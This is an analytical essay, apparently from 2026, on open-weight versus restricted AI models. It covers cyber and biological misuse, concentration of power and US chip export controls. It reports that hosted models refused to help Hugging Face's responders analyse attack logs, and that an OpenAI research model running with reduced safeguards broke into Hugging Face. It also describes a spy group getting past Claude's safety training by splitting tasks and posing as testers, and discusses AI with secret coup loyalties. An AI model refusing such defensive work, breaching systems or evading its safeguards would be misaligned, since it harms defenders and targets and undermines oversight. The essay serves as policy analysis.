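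But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received detailed context, such as which parts of the code to look at and what kind of flaw to look for. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another security company, tested how much such help matters. None of the models it tested found the flaw when given a whole file. They came closer when given only the faulty function, but none identified the main problem reliably. They succeeded reliably only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked.

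*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the right source file for each of six bugs linked to Mythos, without describing the bug. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, one in all three attempts and the other in two. Claude Opus 4.7 found one bug in one attempt. The open-weight Kimi K2, an older model than K3, submitted many candidates but found none of the bugs.

AISLE's later *System Over Model* describes a program that uses small models to scan an entire codebase with no hint about where to look. AISLE reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. If the result holds up, it answers the main objection. AISLE is describing its own product, but it has published the code, so others can check.

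The substitute in that case is a small model plus the expertise that went into the program around it. Security companies and some criminal groups have that expertise, and publishing the program spreads part of it to everyone else. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that open weights replace the provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking, and that a cheaper but less precise model may cost more overall because people have to sort out its false alarms. The false alarms would most affect the maintainers who are already overwhelmed by Glasswing reports.

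Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that AISLE's report and a similar one leave open whether Mythos is still better at building working exploits. The governments' joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that the strongest closed models were still better at this, at least in July. This is a good argument for restriction, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can fix a flaw without one. A single substitution rate does not capture that difference. In mid-2026, restriction seems to have withheld more of what attackers needed than of what defenders needed. Defenders still lost something, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is urgent.

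### Misuse of hosted and downloaded models

The best-documented case of misuse involved a hosted model. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group that it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. To get past the model's safety training, it split the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets.

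Nobody could have done that if the group had been running downloaded weights on its own machines. The case also casts doubt on the idea that sophisticated adversaries already have adequate substitutes. A state-backed group presumably had many other options in 2025, yet it used an American company's server, where staff could watch what it did. But Anthropic stopped the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and closing an account doesn't stop a group from opening another or switching to an open-weight model.

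There is less public evidence about attackers' use of open-weight models. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described LameHug, malware that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. But LameHug reached the model through a hosted service, whose operator could in principle have blocked it.

Hosts can detect and report misuse, while the developer of a downloaded model can't see how anyone uses it. A count of known incidents would therefore make hosted models look worse than they are. Investigators may also recognise AI-written code without learning which model wrote it. Hackaday, for example, describes a group that exploited a newly disclosed OpenSSH flaw to install a backdoor. The backdoor appeared to be AI-written, but that doesn't establish whether the model was hosted.

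An incident in July 2026 showed how safeguards can delay defenders. An internal OpenAI research model, running in a security test with reduced safeguards, had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey's account, the team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant no outside provider saw the material.

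The incident is little evidence for or against publishing model weights, since OpenAI had never released the model behind the attack. But it is strong evidence that a filter can block a defender during an attack. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a vetted open-weight model ready for work that hosted models refuse. Anthropic's two-day target for approving incident responders works for a team that applies in advance, but is much too slow for one that applies during a break-in.

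### Why biology is different

Commey's opportunists gain nearly a full unit of access from release, but access helps them little if they can't use it. The best direct evidence on this in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

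This result is only partly reassuring. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the comparison rests on about nine successes. A trial this size could reliably detect only a very large effect on completion, roughly a tripling. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The models dated from mid-2025, and 2026 models may be considerably more useful.

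The trial's results also don't cover people who already have laboratory skills. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. That concern involves sophisticated adversaries, who can do more with good advice than a novice can.

Defenders face a harder task against pathogens than they do in software. A developer can send the same patch to millions of computers at almost no extra cost, even if some owners are slow to install it. A vaccine needs safety trials and factories, and every dose has to be delivered and injected. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines backed by large trials in December. That was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world's population still had to wait until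 well into 2021 or longer for a dose. Defenders may also not know which pathogen to prepare for until people fall ill, whereas they can look for software flaws before an attack. Better ventilation and screening of synthetic DNA orders would help against many pathogens, but somebody has to pay for the ventilation equipment and make DNA companies screen their orders.

If a biological defence takes two years to put in place on average, μ is 0.5. With Commey's rate for adversaries, a six-month window would then work about 18% of the time, and even an endless one only 34%. A few months of early access for vaccine researchers is therefore a poor reason to think that publishing the weights afterwards will be safe. The case for restricting dangerous capabilities for much longer is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, and restriction hinders defenders less if approved biologists can use the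 hosted model without the biology filters, as Anthropic has planned. Restriction would still do little to stop a state that already had a substitute, and only the slow physical defences would help against such a state.

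## Which regime puts more power in few hands?

If the most dangerous biological capabilities have to stay restricted for years, someone has to decide who may use them during that time. Supporters of restriction accept that, while critics think the gatekeeper is the greater danger. Both sides tend to assume that closed models concentrate power and open weights spread it, which is largely true of the power to use a model. But publishing weights does much less to spread the power to build the next one.

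### When a few people could kill millions

The most general argument for restriction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because others would have discovered it too. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries and raid people's homes, and even then extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks humanity avoided the easier kind of bomb through luck rather than wisdom.

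Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably settle high-stakes problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

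For AI, the argument runs like this:

1. A future model could let a small group cause mass death with materials it can obtain.
2. If enough people have the model, some of them will use it that way.
3. The police can't watch everybody closely enough to stop them.
4. So people should need permission to use such a model.

The second premise depends on the number of users. Suppose each user has a one in ten million chance per year of carrying out such an attack. With 1,000 vetted users, the annual chance of at least one attack is about 0.01%. With a million users it is nearly 10%, and with 100 million an attack is almost certain. These figures are invented, and they slightly overstate the benefit of restricting access, because people who take the trouble to bypass restrictions are probably more dangerous than average.

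The first premise is harder to defend for existing models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. This result doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which is about what technology will eventually make possible, but a government can't use that argument to decide when to start restricting access.

Bostrom thinks a general defence against inventions of this kind would take real-time surveillance of the whole world, which would give somebody far more power than any AI company has now. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis settles whether such surveillance is desirable. For biology he suggests a narrower measure, much like hosted access to a model. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

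In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) respond to the worry by proposing that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences that record where each chip is, and help companies protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal staff. Countries could also agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Virologists could still use the restricted capabilities after proving who they are.

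The three don't expect to keep advanced AI from rival states. They think security good enough to stop a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also reject a single American project to build superintelligence, because China would detect it and sabotage it. So even these strong supporters of restriction want several governments and companies to have advanced AI.

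One proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* would still give a gatekeeper unusual power. Chips could need regular authorisation to keep working, and could shut themselves down after crossing a border. The paper compares this to disabling a stolen iPhone, but a phone's owner decides when to disable it. With chips, whoever issued the authorisations would decide, and could disable a university's chips as easily as a smuggler's.

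### The gatekeeper as the threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the opposite danger, that one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. Doing so has always required soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts could replace these people and obey one person. If many groups had such AI, they could keep one another in check. But developers will probably withhold the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons research and advanced hacking, for safety reasons. A few people inside a company or government would then have capabilities that nobody else could match.

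Davidson and colleagues call this exclusive access. They expect fewer companies to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and think a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each company. Executives could cite productivity to demand a version of the AI without safeguards, and once AI systems had replaced the researchers, few employees would be left to notice or object.

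The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. That is about the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast about a situation nobody has seen, but if it is even roughly right, it would no longer be reassuring that open-weight models lag by only a few months.

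The people with exclusive access could build AI systems with secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve a company or an army while working for one person, and could pass that loyalty to the systems it helped to design. People plotting a coup wouldn't need to control a whole army. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 because the rest of the forces didn't intervene.

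All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They also list reasons why the number of leading developers might grow. In the data they cite, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. They considered such reasons weaker than the ones for concentration. So far, companies have held only short leads over one another, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can see much less about who inside those companies may use which systems, and a competitive market does the least to address that part of the argument.

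Publishing weights is not among the report's main remedies. Davidson and colleagues want developers to:

- share their most capable systems with several independent bodies;
- let auditors look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code;
- disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power;
- set up security that restrains senior executives as well as outsiders.

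Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging AI projects into one unless that is the only way to reduce some other risk.

The report also recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, but a general who downloaded an open-weight model could train the refusals out of it in private. Publishing a model's weights would end exclusive access to it but also remove a safeguard against the people who already have the most soldiers and chips.

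The access rules that companies introduced in 2026 do little about this danger, because Anthropic's verification tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak apply to customers, whereas the plotters in this argument control access themselves. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards they propose. They have more confidence in safeguards that no one person can cancel, such as terms of service enforced by technical means and oversight from outside the company.

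### Defence instead of restriction

In a November 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to avoid choosing between dangerous users and dangerous gatekeepers. He proposed "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He wanted to speed up inventions that protect people without requiring anyone to decide who deserves protection. For example, an air filter that removes viruses protects everyone in the room and gives its maker no power over them.

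Buterin did suggest a restriction in January 2025, as a last resort. The chips in large data centres would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running, and these bodies could only approve all the chips or none. This switch would be as drastic as the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but nobody could use it against a single rival.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a longer case for defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Instead of restriction, they propose resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments could keep a capability scarce only through increasingly harsh measures. Restriction would also leave people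 depending on fewer models, and a flaw in one could expose everyone who relied on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A country that had counted on scarcity would be badly prepared if a model's weights leaked.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests how to recognise government action that needs an especially strong justification. Such action restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, puts the burden on people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The directive that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June fits all three descriptions fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor are less critical of early government testing, which they think could give defenders useful time if officials do it well.

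Experience in software security partly supports their position. For years, free programs have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and they came to be used mainly for defence. Project Glasswing also partly supports it, since its main shortage was of people to fix the flaws.

But resilience demands a lot from governments. An official can restrict a model with one letter to one company, whereas resilience needs funding from legislatures and years of work by hospitals, schools and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at this and has mostly neglected it. If the neglect continues, choosing resilience over restriction would in practice leave the public with neither.

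Biology is a harder case for them because physical defences take so long to put in place. They answer that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous substances. These are permission systems too, but they apply at the laboratory supplier, where they affect far fewer people than restrictions on a general-purpose model would. That is a considerable advantage as long as attackers can't get what they need from a supplier who doesn't check.

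Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone ever built one. They recommend promoting such releases cautiously and being ready to change course, though this would affect only later releases. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it will keep behaving like earlier inventions. The reply still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because falling behind on defence would be even more dangerous if AI is unlike anything before it.

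### The letter of 24 July

The argument about competition intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

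The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They say customers can keep control of their data and avoid getting locked into one supplier, and that competition between suppliers lowers prices. In their view, a few closed models would be "single points of failure", with faults that outsiders can't detect. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and help smaller developers get computing power.

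Many of the signatories would profit from that policy. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell more chips when people run more models. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power, while Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for a fee. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concludes that the industry is dividing along economic lines, with hardware companies favouring open weights and developers of closed models more sceptical. Yet Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend after publication. They gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

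As Axios points out in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign, which left it alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI still depend on. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

Dario Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. He admitted that a ban on Chinese models in American businesses would shield Anthropic from competition, but said it would do nothing about criminals, since a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to cover them.

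Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His second concern is misuse by criminals. He therefore asks for tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, and cites biology as a field where attackers may gain more.

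Sacks wrote in August that such tests would amount to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same rules. Amodei agrees that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons. If China didn't cooperate, American developers would bear the cost of the tests while open-weight models kept arriving from abroad.

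The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. That could happen even under a rule that treats open and closed models alike. A company that hosts its model can pass a test by adding filters and monitoring, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to make the model itself safe. If the danger is serious, that difference is a reason to have the test, but the test would still leave fewer companies in the market. The limits on chips and distillation would do the same, because they close two of the main routes for catching up with Anthropic.

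Both sides have commercial interests, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make either side wrong. Amodei is right that nobody should assume wide access will help defenders more than attackers, and closed models can fail without outsiders noticing, as the signatories argue.

### Power over users

Gated access gives a company more power over its users than publication does. In June, every customer of Fable 5 lost the model in one evening. A provider can also change a service without telling anyone. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, describes a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Konwinski accepts that Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism and that many people in leading companies mean well, but argues that "good intentions are not a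 governance system". Databricks signed the July letter and has its own interest in cheap models, though that doesn't affect the example.

People who hold the weights are safe from both kinds of interference, and customers who can change hosts are partly protected.

### Power over and within the state

The effect on the state is less clear, because a company that controls access to its models can restrain a government as well as serve it. Early in 2026 the US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* reports that Anthropic refused, although it had a contract worth up to $200 million. Over 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in support. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite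 as a worrying use of state power.

It is uncomfortable for a private company to decide what an elected government's army may do, but it would also be uncomfortable if nobody could refuse to help the government watch its own citizens. No company can stop a government from using an open-weight model this way. Publishing a model's weights therefore reduces AI companies' power over the state, but it can increase the state's power over everyone else, since a government can usually afford to run many more copies than its critics can. Critics still benefit from having copies that the state can't easily take away.

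A small number of providers may also find it easier to shape the rules in their own favour. Brookings warns of this "regulatory capture" if a handful of closed companies dominate American AI. But the companies that support open weights also have influence in Washington, as they include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The government's unpublished framework, which was due a week after the letter, reportedly exempts American open-weight models. The exemption shows that the policy the signatories wanted had support in government as well as in industry, though the timing doesn't show that the letter led to it.

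### Power over markets

Open weights probably make the market for AI services more competitive. A startup can build a product on K3 without OpenAI's permission, and a buyer can threaten to switch. But some of the profit then moves to other large companies. Axios expects models to become more like a commodity if open weights win, which would lower the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic and help companies that sell chips. Nvidia can therefore sincerely support competition among AI developers while depending on there being far less competition among chip makers.

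The evidence on concentration is mixed, because leaders are becoming scarcer while followers become more numerous, with or without open weights. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, although more than twenty groups had trained expensive models in the preceding years. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that help explain this. The cost of developing a leading model multiplies by about 2.5 each year, while the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a company that wants to stay at the front has to spend about six times as much, while one that is content with the old level needs only a ninth of the computing power.

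Brookings notes that investors have also put far less into companies that publish weights than into OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these figures isolates the effect of open weights, because nobody can observe the same market without them. The figures do suggest that very few companies can afford to develop the next generation of models, even though many can offer the capability of last year's.

Konwinski draws a similar conclusion, so he doesn't think openness alone is enough. He wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work with computing power on the scale of the leading companies, though he doesn't expect it to match the largest private budgets. Without such a commons, people who download K3 can use it indefinitely, but they have to wait for a much better model until a company with a very large cluster decides to publish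 one.

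## Who can build an advanced system, and not only use one?

Very few companies have a cluster that large. Anyone else who wants to build an advanced model has to rent chips, get them from a government, pool them with strangers or start from weights somebody else has trained. Since 2022 the United States has also used export controls to limit which countries and companies can get the best chips.

### Who owns the chips

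AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that chips Google designed itself made up three-quarters of its share.

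Two of the leading developers own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
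| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

Anthropic has since begun renting from SpaceX as well, so two of the companies it rents from build competing models. The five developers together used less than a third of the chips sold by then. Much of the rest went to selecting adverts, recommending videos or serving other cloud customers, so a few companies outside the table, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also have enough hardware to train a frontier model.

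Ownership is just as uneven between countries. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in scientific supercomputers, but Epoch AI found in May 2025 that they had only marginal roles in AI. Nearly everybody also depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

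These figures go out of date quickly, since the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months (Epoch AI).

### What a frontier training run needs

The number of chips a training run needs is

N = C / (u × t)

where C is the total number of operations (FLOP), u is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at best. In a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable value for u.

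Over 100 days, a training run on the scale of GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would then need about 5,800 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need about 145,000 H100s over the same period.

Even 145,000 chips is only a twelfth of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year, but the final run is a small part of the work. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and development and serving customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, so a company with only enough chips for the final run would have none left to work out what to train.

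### Chip controls before November 2026

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data with one another more slowly, so the rule did not cover them.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tightened the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS dropped the test of how fast chips exchange data, added one based on performance relative to a chip's size, and effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. The new rule also covered chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China.

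BIS measures a chip's performance in units of total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 (989.5 × 16). Its 8-bit operations are half as long but run twice as fast, so they give the same TPP. The 2023 rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

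In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could have bought chips without limit, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would normally have been refused. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), each remaining country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. It could have doubled that by giving Washington security commitments. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, would have needed no licence (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)).

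The Diffusion Rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It would therefore have put both the means of building a frontier model and the finished model under one licensing system. It would also have limited friendly countries such as India and Brazil, as well as rivals.

No company ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, it was unclear which sales to Chinese companies outside China needed a licence. A year after the announcement, BIS issued guidance that these sales did need one. One industry source thought exporters had by then shipped hundreds of thousands of chips to such companies while the rules were unclear (The Standard's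 *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*).

In January 2026, the administration also loosened an older control. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 for China with a case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029.

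### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which bought them in large numbers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how some of these countries suddenly became leading importers. The company sent in its data and got back a trained model without any chip entering China.

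BIS closed most of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The text states its aim as keeping companies in the listed countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", in a passage that Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) A seller needs a licence if all of the following are true:

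1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
3. That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.
4. The seller knows this, or is aware that it is very likely.

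The limit applies to the total for all such customers. It also covers "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one. BIS expects the seller to obtain the results of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and if the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

A data centre operator that already has the chips needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review (2026). Operators that were already doing so on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule also covers renting to a foreign company that trains models for a Chinese one.

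BIS will review applications case by case. The rule counts all the computing power a customer can reach, whether the customer uses it to train models or only to run them. The one exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, so a Chinese shopping app can keep running its recommendations abroad. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, which is understandable because American officials can inspect them and order them to cut a customer off.

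The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. In the other five countries, a recipient with American headquarters or an American parent needs no licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with new chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. Malaysia may end up with just as much computing power, but American companies will own more of it.

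The rule may not survive in court in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. Congress did not pass the bill. BIS has a better argument for the parts that restrict chip sales according to how the buyer will use the chips, because export law has long restricted sales on that basis.

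BIS now also claims that the 2023 wording "for an entity" always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object.

### What 750 chips can do

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can offer its Chinese customers 757 H100s without crossing the limit. Suppose one company rents 750 of them and uses them all for a single task. Each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so together they perform 3 × 10¹⁷.

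| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 scale (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| The Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic and that no chip ever breaks or sits idle. Training in 8 bits might be up to twice as fast, but a GPT-4-scale run would still take at least a year. Newer chips don't help much, because the limit is in TPP and a faster chip uses up more of it. Only 222 of Nvidia's B300s fit under the limit, and they may be worse for training than 757 H100s, because the B300 gets its very high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly for running models.

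So the limit rules out a frontier run at any single data centre. It is much less of an obstacle to a company building a good model with an efficient method. DeepSeek-V3's base model scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and 750 chips could train another like it in about four months. The limit will also allow more capable models each year as methods improve, unless BIS lowers it.

A company could try to rent 700 chips at each of ten data centres. If it kept the sites separate, it would have ten small clusters useful for experiments. If it used them together for one large run, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres and add up their TPP.

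### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Smugglers also bypass the licence system, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is more than SpaceXAI was using at the time, and roughly 870 times the remote-access limit.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s were diverted. Nearly all of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling,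 which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling investigators missed. The total is far lower if they caught 80% of it than if they caught 10%. Epoch's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics provide some independent support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

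Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power under Epoch's central estimate. The whole country would then have had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Large numbers of chips have been smuggled past the export controls, but the controls have still kept China far behind in computing power.

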